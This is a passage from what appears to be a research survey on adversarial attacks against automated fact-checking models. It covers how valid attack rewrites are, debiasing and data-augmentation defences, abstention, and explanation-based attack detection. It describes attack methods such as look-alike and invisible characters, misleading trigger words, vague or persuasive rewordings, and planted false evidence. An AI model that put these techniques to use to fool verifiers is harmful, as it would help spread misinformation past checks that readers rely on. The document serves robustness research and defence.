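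|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, omission, Gemma-7B | 41.1% | 40.3% | 20.5% | 2.1% |
| Mistral-7B, complex, BERT | 90.0% | 60.7% | 89.4% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1, detail added, BERT | 11.2% | 11.2% | 10.0% | 11.2% |

An embedding represents a whole sentence, so replacing one year with another barely changes it, although the year may decide the verdict. Fluency is even less relevant, since a language model can write a fluent sentence about any year. In the last row, the fluency filter discarded four successful rewrites that had all passed AtomEval's check.

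A 2024 competition shows how far automatic scores can differ from human judgement. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes six teams that attacked several classifiers, including a RoBERTa verifier trained to resist attacks. For each team, people compared 100 successful attacks on FEVER examples with the originals. The last column is the share of verdicts changed multiplied by the share of attacks that kept the meaning, a rough equivalent of VASR.

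| Team | Main edits | Verdicts changed | Automatic meaning score | Meaning kept, according to people | Valid successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMU_NLP | Characters and words | 68% | 0.78 | 96% | 65% |
| TurQUaz | Split words, look-alike characters | 100% | 0.75 | 62% | 62% |
| SINAI | Look-alike characters | 50% | 0.89 | 99% | 50% |
| Palöri | Words | 100% | 0.68 | 14% | 14% |
| OpenFact | Words | 100% | 0.82 | 11% | 11% |
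| TextTrojaners | Words | 100% | 0.84 | 7% | 7% |

TextTrojaners had the highest BODEGA score on this task but the fewest valid attacks. SINAI had the lowest BODEGA score, but people thought almost all of its attacks kept the meaning. A human can still read a word spelled with look-alike characters, whereas replacing one word in a short factual claim usually changes the claim's meaning.

In *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024*, Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues (2024) examined a sample of their own attacks, including some from other tasks. They found that about half introduced false information, such as changing a "professional athlete" to a "professional maid". About a quarter reversed a negation, and only about 15% fully kept the meaning.

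### How reliable is AtomEval's own check?

Cen and colleagues had two experts judge 400 of the rewrites. The check accepted 210 of these, including 170 of the 180 that the experts considered valid, so its precision was 80.95% and its recall was 94.44%. A version that checked each rewrite as a whole, instead of splitting the claim into atoms, accepted 278, of which only about 60% were valid.

The check is therefore somewhat lenient, which matters most where the VASR is low. It wrongly passed 40 of the 220 invalid rewrites, or 18%. At that rate, it would have passed about 240 of the 1,319 rewrites that changed Gemma's verdict even if none had been valid. It passed only 180, so its error rate on this group must have been lower, but many of those 180 could still be invalid. The result for GPT-4.1's complex rewrites against BERT is more reliable, because the same error rate would explain at most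 34 of the 171 that passed.

The model that tests the atoms was trained on FEVER, as were both verifiers. If all three learned the same shortcuts, the check may fail on the same wording that the verifiers get wrong.

The criterion itself also has a problem, because AtomEval tests whether the original statement survives, which is not quite the same as whether the correct verdict is still Refuted. The study's rewrites of the claim "Danger UXB is a desk" show the difference. The evidence describes *Danger UXB* as a British television series, and the verdicts in the table follow the most natural reading of that evidence.

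| What the rewrite claims | Correct verdict | Would a switch to Supported count towards VASR? |
|---|---|---|
| It is a desk once used in a government office | Refuted | Yes |
| It is a piece of furniture | Refuted | No |
| It is a television series | Supported | No |
| It is a type of desk that shares its name with a television series | Not Enough Info | Yes |
| A bomb-disposal device is often a setting for TV series | Not Enough Info | No |

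A verifier that accepted the furniture claim would be making a real error, but VASR would leave it out because "furniture" is vaguer than "desk". VASR does count a changed verdict on the claim about a desk that shares its name with the television series, even though evidence about the series does not rule out such a desk. That claim was one of GPT-4.1's complex rewrites, the group with the highest VASR, and the study does not report how many others relied on a shared name. Even the "valid" rewrite about *Reign Over Me* is debatable, since the evidence does not mention what insiders reported.

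The last row matters for the omission results. These verifiers could not answer Not Enough Info, and about 72% of their training claims were Supported, which may have made Supported their default for vague claims. A VASR of 0.27% means that Mistral's omissions almost never helped the original falsehood pass, but Gemma's other changed verdicts were not necessarily correct. According to AtomEval's automatic labels, 45% of the invalid omission rewrites that changed Gemma's verdict replaced the original statement with something the evidence supported. In the rest, Gemma may often have been wrong to answer Supported, but about a different claim from the original.

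Cen and colleagues tested only English claims from FEVER, with fixed evidence. They did not test longer statements, evidence spread over several pages or systems that search the web.

### Earlier warnings

In 2019, the organisers of the FEVER 2.0 competition were already lowering each attack's score in proportion to its share of invalid claims. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) argued in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that a successful attack must fool the model and, depending on its purpose, may also have to preserve the text's meaning, avoid new grammatical errors, stay close to the original spelling and look unaltered to a reader.

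Morris and colleagues tested two attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms, mostly in film reviews. One attack turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". People rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the edits kept the meaning. The attacks averaged 3.28 and 2.70, below the minimum of 4 that the researchers required.

Morris and colleagues then made one of the attacks, TextFooler, stricter by using human ratings to set higher similarity thresholds and adding a grammar checker. The table shows its success rate against BERT models.

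| Dataset | Task | Original limits | Stricter limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | Business reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | Film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The last two tasks are the closest to claim verification, but nobody rated whether those rewrites kept the original meaning. The drop of 71 to 88 points also doesn't directly measure how many attacks were invalid, because strict thresholds exclude some valid rewrites along with the invalid ones and leave the attacker fewer words to try.

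Looser limits had also made TextFooler seem better than the older genetic attack. When Morris and colleagues tested both on film reviews under the same limits, the genetic attack succeeded slightly more often, with rates of 95.0% against 91.1% under the loose limits and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) collected examples for *Adversarial GLUE* from 14 attack methods on several language tasks. They kept an example only if at least four of five annotators gave it the original label, and about 10% of the generated examples qualified. The original label may still be correct for some of the other 90%, because an example was also rejected if two of the five annotators misread it.

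Human errors on unedited text are therefore a necessary comparison. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people to label original and altered reviews as positive or negative. They gave the expected label to 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the altered texts. About 28% of the attacks appeared to fail, but the edits account for only about 17 points of that, because people also mislabelled 11% of the originals. Results varied widely by attack, from 55% correct labels for the worst two, which is close to guessing, to 87.5% for the best.

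### When people disagree about meaning

Even careful annotators sometimes disagree about whether two claims mean the same thing. Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Study | What annotators judged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| CLEF-2024 competition | Does the edited text keep the meaning, change it or make no sense? | 0.52 |
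| CAMOUFLAGE | Are the original and rewritten claims equivalent? | 0.61 |
| AtomEval | Does the rewrite keep the original statement? | 0.84 |

The annotators in *CAMOUFLAGE* (2025), a study of claims rewritten by a language model, agreed perfectly on whether the rewrites were readable. They disagreed only about meaning, so poor writing cannot explain the disagreement. AtomEval's annotators may have agreed more because they only had to find one statement in the rewrite and could ignore changes in tone or emphasis. They were also experts, and the studies used different texts, so the figures are only loosely comparable.

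More annotators would not always resolve disagreements about whether one sentence follows from another, the same kind of judgement that AtomEval's check makes. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) cites earlier research by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who found that people interpret some examples differently even in datasets with high overall agreement. *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024) notes that paraphrase datasets usually have one to five annotations per pair, which may be too few to reveal such differences. It collected 20 or 21 for some pairs.

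A high similarity rating does not guarantee that two sentences are paraphrases. In *PARAPHRASUS* (2024), two annotators examined sentence pairs rated as highly similar in an older dataset. They sometimes agreed that a pair with the top score was not a paraphrase, and that a pair with a lower score was.

A more practical test is whether one fact-check could answer both claims. *Claim Matching Beyond English to Scale Global Fact-Checking* (2021) used this idea to define "very similar" messages. Asking annotators directly about a hypothetical fact-check did not help, so the researchers gave them written definitions and examples instead.

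Language models can do some of this work. In *Peerify* (2026), GPT-5-mini (2025) matched a human annotator in 89.3% of 150 cases when classifying whether two claims expressed the same proposition. Agreement was lowest, at 84%, on a set with many long or unclear claims. The test did not include adversarial rewrites, which are often long and unclear too.

### What a robustness test should report

A robustness test should give the success rate both with and without invalid rewrites. People should check the rewrites that changed a verdict, because a random sample of all rewrites can be misleading. AtomEval's check accepted 52.5% of the 400 rewrites in the expert sample, but only 35% of those that changed BERT's verdict and 14% of those that changed Gemma's. The 90% label preservation that Leite and colleagues found for persuasive claims came from a random sample, so it may not hold for the claims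 that made their verifiers give wrong verdicts.

Annotators who have not seen the original claim should give each rewrite a new verdict based on the evidence, with Not Enough Info as an option. Researchers could then separate three outcomes that attack success rate combines: a false claim that the model accepted, a verdict that was correct for the new claim, and an error about a claim that the evidence does not settle. Annotators should also judge some unedited claims to show how often they disagree with the dataset's labels.

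When annotators disagree about which rewrites are valid, a range is more informative than a single figure. The lower end would count only rewrites that all annotators consider valid, and the upper end would also count those that a majority accepts. Comparisons between attacks should use the same validity rules and the same number of attempts per claim.

Tests also need to include true claims. AtomEval used only false ones, so it cannot show how much of the sabotage reported in the persuasion tests is real.

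## Which defences restore accuracy, and at what cost?

Most published defences try to stop models from predicting a label from the claim's wording, which is one cause of brittleness. Researchers usually judge these defences on the symmetric test, where wording gives no clue to the label, and then check accuracy on ordinary FEVER claims. Those claims contain the same cues as the training data, so a verifier that stops using the cues will lose some correct guesses. A small drop in FEVER accuracy may therefore result from reading the evidence properly.

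### Making the exceptions count for more

In 2019, Schuster and colleagues changed how much each training claim counted, without changing the verifier's design. Suppose "did not" occurs in 100 training claims, of which 80 are Refuted, 10 Supported and 10 Not Enough Info. If each Supported or Not Enough Info claim counts eight times, the phrase has a total weight of 80 under every label and no longer predicts the label.

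Real claims contain many phrases at once, so a program searches for the extra weights, α, that minimise this sum:

Sum over phrases of (the phrase's largest weighted share under any one label) + λ × (overall size of the extra weights)

The second term stops the weights from growing too large, and λ sets how strict it is. The verifier then trains on a weighted loss, where the loss for each claim measures how far the output is from the correct label:

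Training loss = sum over claims of (1 + α) × (loss on the claim)

On FEVER, reweighting reduced the share of "did not" that fell in Refuted claims from 83% to 35%, close to the third that an even split across the three labels would give. BERT's accuracy on the new symmetric pairs rose by only 3.3 points, from 58.3% to 61.6%, and its accuracy on ordinary claims fell by 1.6 points. The older ESIM model gained 3.4 points on the symmetric pairs and lost 4.8 on ordinary claims. Even after reweighting, BERT scored 23 points lower on the symmetric pairs than on ordinary claims, so phrases like "did not" were only part of the problem.

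### Training alongside a claim-only model

A list of phrases will miss subtler cues. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, used a claim-only model to find the giveaways instead. Their first method, product of experts, multiplies the two models' probabilities during training:

Combined probability of a label = (claim-only probability × verifier's probability) / (sum of the same product over all labels)

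Loss = −log(combined probability of the correct label)

When the claim-only model gets a claim right, little loss remains, so training on that claim barely changes the verifier. After training, the researchers use the verifier without the claim-only model.

For a claim containing "did not", the claim-only model might give Refuted a probability of 0.90 and the other two labels 0.05 each, while the half-trained verifier might give Refuted 0.40 and the others 0.30 each. Multiplying the two models' probabilities for each label gives 0.36 for Refuted and 0.015 for each of the others, which add up to 0.39.

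- If Refuted is correct, its combined probability is 0.36 / 0.39 = 0.92, and the loss is 0.08. Ordinary training would give a loss of 0.92.
- If Supported is correct, its combined probability is 0.015 / 0.39 = 0.04, and the loss is 3.26. Ordinary training would give 1.20.

The verifier therefore learns mostly from claims whose wording points to the wrong label.

Their second method, debiased focal loss, scales the ordinary loss directly:

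Loss = −(1 − claim-only probability of the correct label)^γ × log(verifier's probability of the correct label)

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues set γ to 2. The table compares the losses for the same half-trained verifier. It adds a third claim, for which the claim-only model has no cue to use and assigns each label a probability of one third.

| Training claim | Ordinary loss | Product of experts | Debiased focal loss |
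|---|---|---|---|
| "Did not", correctly Refuted | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| "Did not", correctly Supported | 1.20 | 3.26 | 1.09 |
| No cue, correctly Refuted | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.41 |

With BERT, product of experts raised accuracy on the symmetric test by 9.8 points, from 56.5% to 66.3%, and debiased focal loss raised it by 7.5 points. The two methods differed more on ordinary claims, where debiased focal loss lowered accuracy from 86.0% to 83.1% and product of experts raised it slightly, to 86.5%. *Learning from others' mistakes* reprints the 86.5% as 84.46%, which makes the remaining gap between ordinary and symmetric accuracy look like 18 points instead of 20. Product of experts is also easier to tune. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, some settings of debiased focal loss reduced accuracy on both kinds of claim.

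Both methods require knowing in advance that the giveaways are in the claim. *Learning from others' mistakes* drops that requirement by pairing BERT with a small, weak model that is also given the evidence and is expected to learn mainly shortcuts. Symmetric accuracy rose from 55.1% to 60.0%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 85.6% to 82.0%. Mixing in some of the ordinary loss raised ordinary accuracy to 85.3% but lowered symmetric accuracy to 57.9%. *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (2023), which trains a separate bias model for each label, reports better results, with 85.6% ordinary accuracy and 68.1% symmetric accuracy.

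A debiased verifier may still encode the cue it was trained not to rely on. According to *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021), these methods can make the bias easier to find inside the model, even as the model's answers depend less on it.

### Subtracting the claim-only answer

CLEVER, introduced by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Debiasing for Fact Verification*, makes the correction after training. It trains a verifier and a claim-only model separately, then subtracts one output from the other:

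Score of a label = (verifier's probability) − α × (claim-only probability)

α controls how much of the claim-only model's score to subtract from the verifier's, and the label with the highest result becomes the verdict. In one of the paper's examples, the claim and evidence list the same US states that allow electrocution, except that one has Idaho where the other has Virginia. The verifier gives Supported a score of 0.89, apparently because of the word "is", which is common in supported claims, and the claim-only model gives Supported 0.98. With α at 1, Supported falls to −0.09 and Refuted gets +0.09, so the verdict changes to Refuted, the correct label.

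The same calculation can also turn a correct verdict into a wrong one. If the evidence had matched the claim and the verifier had given Supported 0.97, the score would still have been negative and the verdict still Refuted, even though both models gave the right label a high probability. With two labels and α at 1, the rule returns Supported only if the verifier gives that label a higher probability than the claim-only model does.

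On the symmetric pairs, CLEVER raised BERT's accuracy from 72.1% to 84.7%, compared with 76.4% for product of experts and 78.9% for CrossAug, a method that adds training data. BERT's initial accuracy is much higher than in the earlier papers, probably because Xu and colleagues removed all Not Enough Info claims from training. A verifier trained with that label can lose points by choosing it, since it is never correct on this test. Removing it may alone raise accuracy by about 13 points, more than any of the earlier loss functions did, so gains from the two settings aren't directly comparable.

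CLEVER's other large gain, from 78.1% to 90.2%, came on Hard, a set containing only claims that a claim-only model gets wrong. Subtracting that model's wrong answers can only help, so some gain was almost guaranteed. Hard contains 3,317 of the 16,664 development claims. The claim-only model is right on the other 80%, where subtracting its output can only turn correct verdicts into errors. Xu and colleagues don't report accuracy on the full development set, so how much accuracy CLEVER loses on ordinary claims is unknown. They acknowledge that when a claim has no obvious bias, the subtraction removes useful information.

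### Evidence that differs by one fact

Another family of defences adds training examples whose wording cannot give the answer away. Lee, Won and colleagues (2021), in *CrossAug*, generate them automatically from Supported claims:

1. A language model rewrites the claim so that the evidence refutes it, for example by changing "over 30 days" to "less than 10 days".
2. A program looks for the replaced words in the evidence and makes the same swap there.
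3. The two claims and two versions of the evidence combine into four pairs, two Supported and two Refuted.

CrossAug skips its second step, altering the evidence, if rewriting the claim changed more than three words, because longer swaps often produce nonsense. Most of the accuracy gain comes from the altered evidence. Adding only the new claims raised BERT's accuracy on the symmetric test from 58.8% to 61.0%, whereas pairing the original claims with altered evidence raised it to 67.1%. The full method reached 68.9% but lowered accuracy on ordinary claims by 0.8 points. It also suits small datasets. With 1% of FEVER's training data, it scored higher on the symmetric test than ordinary training did with all of the data. However, CrossAug has an advantage on that test because its training data has the same four-pair structure.

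Swapping words works less well when a claim depends on several pieces of evidence. *EXPLAIN, EDIT, GENERATE* (2023) describes a way to produce label-flipping examples for such claims, and *Mining the Explainability and Generalization* (2024) uses edited evidence to train a large language model as a verifier.

Wikipedia editors produce contrasting evidence whenever they correct or update a fact. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, collected more than 100,000 such revisions into a dataset called VitaminC. One edit updated sales of the Toyota Prius from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. Annotators wrote one claim that sales were below 5 million and another that they were above 5 million, so each version of the sentence supports one claim and refutes the other. The dataset also includes invented revisions to FEVER evidence,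 which bring the total to nearly 489,000 claim-evidence pairs.

The table gives the accuracy of ALBERT-xlarge, a variant of BERT, after training on different data. Atanasova and colleagues built the trigger claims around words chosen to mislead a verifier.

| Training data | Ordinary FEVER | Symmetric | FEVER 2.0 attacks | Trigger claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 96.5% | 87.1% | 72.6% | 32.8% |
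| FEVER and VitaminC | 96.1% | 94.8% | 80.9% | 65.6% |
| VitaminC only | 76.0% | 94.8% | 82.5% | 67.2% |

Training on VitaminC alone raises accuracy on adversarial claims by 10 points but lowers it on FEVER by 20. Training on both VitaminC and FEVER raises adversarial accuracy by 8.4 points and lowers FEVER accuracy by only 0.4. "Get Your Vitamin C!" presents the 10-point gain alongside the loss of less than half a point, but these figures come from different models.

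When Schuster and colleagues fixed the training set's size at 100,000 examples, accuracy on the symmetric and adversarial tests rose as the share of VitaminC examples increased, so extra data alone does not explain the gain. The trigger results are less reliable because that test has only 186 claims.

### Do the gains carry over to other attacks?

Lee and colleagues ran several defences on the same BERT model, which allows a fairer comparison than figures from separate papers. Their test sets included Fool Me Twice, a set of claims people wrote while playing a game, and adversarial claims written to break FEVER systems.

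| Training method | Ordinary FEVER | Symmetric | Adversarial | Fool Me Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.2% | 58.8% | 49.7% | 40.8% |
| Paraphrased claims added | 84.3% | 59.0% | 52.5% | 40.6% |
| Reweighting | 85.6% | 61.9% | 49.9% | 43.8% |
| Product of experts | 86.5% | 65.3% | 51.1% | 46.7% |
| CrossAug | 85.3% | 68.9% | 51.8% | 44.2% |

CrossAug gained 10.1 points on the symmetric test but only 2.1 on the adversarial claims. Adding paraphrases, which hardly affected the symmetric score, did at least as well on the adversarial claims, although results varied by about a point between runs. Reweighting gained almost nothing. A good symmetric score therefore doesn't reliably predict how a verifier will handle other attacks.

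In CLEVER's two-label experiment, accuracy on adversarial claims rose from 61.9% to 68.3%. This gain of 6.4 points was originally reported as a relative gain of 10%, which the survey by Liu and colleagues misstates as around 10 points. Product of experts gained 5.3 points in the same experiment, and the gap between the two methods is within the variation between runs.

VitaminC transferred better, though its best scores were partly due to a larger model. Without any defence, accuracy on the FEVER 2.0 attacks rose from 62.0% with the smallest ALBERT tested to 72.6% with ALBERT-xlarge. That increase was larger than either model gained from training on VitaminC as well as FEVER.

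These methods also offer no obvious remedy for the vague and persuasive claims that did the most damage in Leite and colleagues' tests. Weakening the link between a phrase and a label does not help if the rewording has removed the detail that the evidence contradicts.

Defences against false evidence can be just as narrow. Qazi and colleagues report that RAGDefender, a filter that works well against oddly worded machine-generated passages, detected only 27% to 38% of fluent passages written by a language model.

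### Training on the attack itself

The obvious way to repair a verifier that fails on a certain kind of claim is to train it on examples of that kind. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* tried this with about 700 symmetric pairs, less than 1% of the size of FEVER. Further training on these pairs raised BERT's symmetric accuracy from 74.8% to 87.1% but lowered its ordinary accuracy from 86.9% to 78.8%.

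Researchers call such a loss catastrophic forgetting. The new pairs had only two labels, so the extra training gave the model no reason to keep using Not Enough Info. Elastic weight consolidation limits the damage by penalising changes to the parameters that matter most for the original task:

Loss = (loss on the new examples) + sum over parameters of (λ/2) × F × (new value − old value)²

F estimates how strongly the model's answers on the original data depend on a parameter, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps parameters with a high F close to their old values while letting those with a low F change freely.

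| Training | BERT, ordinary | BERT, symmetric | RoBERTa, ordinary | RoBERTa, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER only | 86.9% | 74.8% | 88.1% | 78.3% |
| Then 700 symmetric pairs | 78.8% | 87.1% | 82.5% | 91.0% |
| Same, with the penalty | 82.2% | 85.1% | 85.1% | 89.6% |
| Pairs mixed into FEVER | 86.9% | 79.2% | 88.1% | 87.0% |

The penalty recovered less than half of the accuracy that BERT and RoBERTa had lost to forgetting. The paper describes the gains from mixing the pairs into FEVER as modest, which is fair for BERT. For RoBERTa, mixing added 8.7 points with no measurable downside and is arguably the better choice.

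The training and test pairs came from the same procedure, so these results don't show whether the models would resist other kinds of attack. *ProoFVer* trained its verifier on attacks from other FEVER 2.0 participants, and the verifier labelled 82.8% of the competition's test claims correctly. The ALBERT model trained only on VitaminC, and not on those attacks, scored 82.5%. The verifiers differ in design, but training on varied contrasting evidence seems to have helped about as much as training on the attacks themselves.

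For current systems that search the web, *DECEIVE-AFC* proposes training the language model on pairs of plain and adversarial claims. This might teach the model to interpret complicated wording, but it would not by itself fix a search that returns the wrong pages.

### Repairing one weakness at a time

Hidey and colleagues redesigned their system for FEVER 2.0, making three main changes to address weaknesses that their own attacks had exposed. They trained it only on ordinary FEVER claims, so its gains don't come from training on the attacks.

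The first is a pointer network that picks Wikipedia pages one at a time, taking account of those already picked. A second pointer network picks sentences in the same way and gives a provisional verdict after each one. For a claim that Michelle Obama's husband was born in Kenya, a sentence saying that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii is not enough until another identifies him as her husband, so the verdict should change from Not Enough Info to Refuted. The system averages these provisional verdicts to reach its final answer.

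The last change is a set of rules for dates. A program extracts the dates from the claim and the evidence, does any addition or subtraction, and compares the results. In one example, the claim is that Soviet Latvia was still in the Soviet Union "3 years after 2009". The program converts this to 2012, finds 1991 in the evidence, and labels the claim Refuted.

| Claim type | Correct labels, first system | Correct labels, repaired system |
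|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 17.0% | 40.7% |
| Unverifiable addition | 48.0% | 80.0% |
| Date manipulation | 31.0% | 53.5% |
| Ambiguous name | 70.8% | 79.2% |
| Word substitution | 33.3% | 29.8% |
| Multi-hop | 55.8% | 33.7% |
| Multi-hop dates | 3.3% | 3.3% |

With the repairs, the FEVER score on ordinary claims rose from 67.1% to 68.8%. The date rules handle expressions such as "4 years before 2005", which the same team had generated from templates, but they could miss dates worded differently. Hidey and colleagues acknowledge that a system built from separate components may need a new repair for each new type of attack.

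### Thirteen of 53 attacks

Liu and colleagues found in 2025 that existing defences addressed 13 of the 53 attacks in their survey. They addressed 10 of the 38 attacks on claims, 2 of the 13 on evidence and 1 of the 2 on claim-evidence pairs.

Calling all 13 "addressed" is generous, because they include multi-hop dates, where the repaired system still got 97% of labels wrong, and word substitution, where it did slightly worse than before. The research also concentrates on the symmetric test, which 8 of the 13 listed defences target. The survey lists no defences against the character edits in FactEval.

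### Cleaning and rewriting the claim

Spelling tricks are the easiest attacks to undo before a claim reaches the verifier. A program can delete invisible characters and use a published table of look-alike characters to restore the usual letters. In the maths tests by Zhuo and colleagues, telling the model to remove invisible characters before answering recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. Deleting them with a program would be more reliable. Correcting misspellings is riskier, because a spelling checker may change the claim by replacing an unusual surname with a common word.

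Cleaning characters does not remove slogans or elaborate phrasing. Hidey and colleagues suggest rewriting claims into the style of FEVER before checking them. A language model could strip out the rhetoric, but it could not recover a missing fact. If an attacker has replaced "Malaysian plover" with "the species", the model has to leave the claim vague or guess which bird was meant. Rewriting can also introduce errors, because language models often soften the claims they edit, and a softened claim may deserve a different verdict.

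Splitting a claim into parts should help when only one detail is false, because the verifier then has to judge that detail separately. But HiSS, which checks claims this way, still lost 15.6 points to the rewordings in *DECEIVE-AFC*. Judging the parts separately can also miss how they fit together, which matters for some claims, such as the one about the Canada Cup player's date of birth.

In another approach, several language models argue about the verdict. *Debating Truth* (2025) reports that its debate system beat every method it was compared with, using both gold and retrieved evidence. A majority vote added only 0.6 points to GPT-4o's accuracy with retrieved evidence. These comparisons vary the evidence, so they don't show whether debate protects against reworded claims.

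### Declining to answer

A verifier can also abstain when its confidence is low, for example by giving a verdict only if its highest probability exceeds a threshold. Suppose it judges 1,000 claims and gets 820 right. If it abstains on 200 claims, 140 of which it would have got wrong, it answers 800 and gets 760 right. Accuracy on the answered claims rises from 82% to 95%, and wrong verdicts fall from 180 to 40. But the verifier also withholds 60 correct verdicts, and a person must check all 200 claims.

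The threshold helps only if the verifier tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Leite and colleagues simulated a worst-case attacker that chooses the rewording that gives the wrong label the highest probability, so the verifier's confidence in the resulting errors may be well above the threshold. A verifier that abstains too readily also misses claims that the evidence supports, as GPT-5 did on HealthVer.

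## Can a program use explanations to detect failures?

A verifier's confidence is a poor way to detect failures when an attacker can make the verifier confidently wrong. Explanations might work better. If a program could use an explanation to detect that a verdict depended on a stock phrase, or on a sentence that does not settle the claim, it could pass the claim to a person instead of publishing the verdict.

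A program can use an explanation to detect failures only if the explanation is faithful, which *ProoFVer* defines as reflecting the information that the system used to reach its decision. A faithful explanation of a wrong verdict may look foolish, which makes it useful as a warning. An explanation can also be plausible but unfaithful, meaning that it convinces a reader but has little to do with how the system reached its verdict.

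### Four kinds of explanation

| Kind | What it consists of | What it would have to reveal about a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Word attributions | A score for each word, estimating its influence on the verdict | The verdict depended on a word such as "not" and hardly at all on the evidence |
| Selected evidence | The sentences that the system marks as decisive | Those sentences do not settle the claim, or the verdict stays the same without them |
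| Written justification | A text giving reasons for the verdict | The point where the reasoning departs from the evidence |
| Step-by-step proof | A list of comparisons between parts of the claim and parts of the evidence | The comparison that the system got wrong |

None of the four is automatically faithful. For example, when Deng and colleagues deleted the sentences that their FEVER-trained Llama model had cited, the model usually kept its verdict, so a monitoring program could have inferred little from those citations about what the verdict depended on.

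### Turning attributions into an alarm

In detection by attribution, a program computes a score for each part of the input, summarises the pattern of scores in a few numbers, and gives those numbers to a second classifier trained to separate normal inputs from adversarial ones.

An early version, for images, comes from Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*. LOO stands for "leave one out", because the method hides one part of the input at a time:

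Score of a part = (model's probability for its answer) − (probability for the same answer with that part hidden)

In a text, the parts would be words. If a verifier gives Refuted a probability of 0.90, and that falls to 0.40 when the program hides the word "failed", then "failed" scores 0.50.

Yang and colleagues noticed that the scores were more spread out for adversarial images than for normal ones. They measured the spread as the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. They conjecture that attacks push an image into a region where the model's answer is unstable. The spread at the output is a less reliable sign of attacks that make the model very confident in its wrong answer. To detect these, the full method also measures the spread for units in the model's middle layers and combines the measurements using logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives each one a weight.

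The table shows how often the method caught images altered by the well-known Carlini and Wagner attack. The detection rate depends on how many false alarms the user accepts. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 categories.

| Images and network | Caught at 1% false alarms | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98% | 98% | 98% |
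| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 86% | 98% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 33% | 84% | 98% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 33% | 70% | 92% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 7% | 66% | 88% |

The method worked almost perfectly on digits. On photographs in 100 categories, it missed most attacks unless the user accepted a false alarm rate far above 1%.

*Interpretability and Transparency-Driven Detection and Transformation of Textual Adversarial Examples (IT-DT)* (Sabir, Babar and Abuadbba, 2023) applied a similar idea to text. The system, later renamed Alert-ME, computes two scores for each word, one from attention (the weights a language model uses to relate words to one another) and one from gradients. It summarises both sets of scores with statistics such as the mean, variance and entropy, adds information about how rare the words are, and passes everything to a classifier built from decision trees.

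They trained the detector on six published attacks that replace words or change letters. The attacks targeted BERT and RoBERTa models that sorted news by topic or judged whether film and restaurant reviews were positive.

The paper reports that the detector's recall was between 86% and 96%, but these figures are identical to its balanced accuracy, which averages the share of attacks caught with the share of normal texts correctly let through. The share of attacks caught, which is the usual meaning of recall, can be calculated from the balanced accuracy and the false-alarm rate, which the paper also gives. For BERT on AG News, balanced accuracy was 90.2% and the detector let through 99.1% of normal texts, so it caught 2 × 90.2 − 99.1, or about 81%, of the attacks.

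| Texts | BERT, attacks caught | BERT, false alarms | RoBERTa, attacks caught | RoBERTa, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | 81% | 0.9% | 74% | 1.5% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 96% | 5.0% | 94% | 7.6% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 93% | 3.9% | 93% | 4.3% |
| Yelp (restaurant reviews) | 89% | 1.6% | 93% | 0.6% |

These are still good results, but the detector raised false alarms more often in a smaller test, where it recognised a median of only 88.5% of the normal texts as normal. The whole system, which also tries to repair the altered words, had a median accuracy of 87% against an attack it had not trained on. That figure includes cases that the system failed to repair but correctly handed to a person.

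Neither detector was tested on claim verification, and there are two reasons to doubt that the results would carry over. First, the text detector looks directly for rare words, which attacks that use odd synonyms or misspellings leave behind. But the vague and persuasive claims that did the most damage in the tests by Leite and colleagues consist mostly of ordinary words. Second, a verifier has to compare two texts, so a high score for "not" may reflect a shortcut or careful reading, depending on the evidence.

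### Which evidence moved the verdict?

Bussotti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Role of Evidence in Data-Driven Fact-Checking*, studied attributions in actual claim verifiers. They scored whole pieces of evidence instead of words, using two standard attribution methods called LIME and SHAP. Both methods keep the claim fixed, remove different combinations of evidence, and record how the verifier's output changes. They then split the output into parts:

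Verifier's output ≈ baseline + sum of the contributions of the evidence pieces

Suppose a verifier gives Refuted a probability of 0.70 with no evidence, 0.75 with sentence A alone, 0.72 with sentence B alone, and 0.80 with both. SHAP averages how much each sentence adds to the probability over every order in which the sentences can be added. Sentence A adds 0.05 if it comes first and 0.08 if it comes second, so its contribution is 0.065. Sentence B adds 0.02 or 0.05, so its contribution is 0.035. The baseline of 0.70, which the verifier gives with no evidence, makes up most of the final 0.80.

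A large baseline could therefore indicate that a verifier is classifying the claim by its wording, much as a claim-only model does. Bussotti and colleagues caution that this reading is too simple, because the baseline also includes any general bias the verifier has toward one label.

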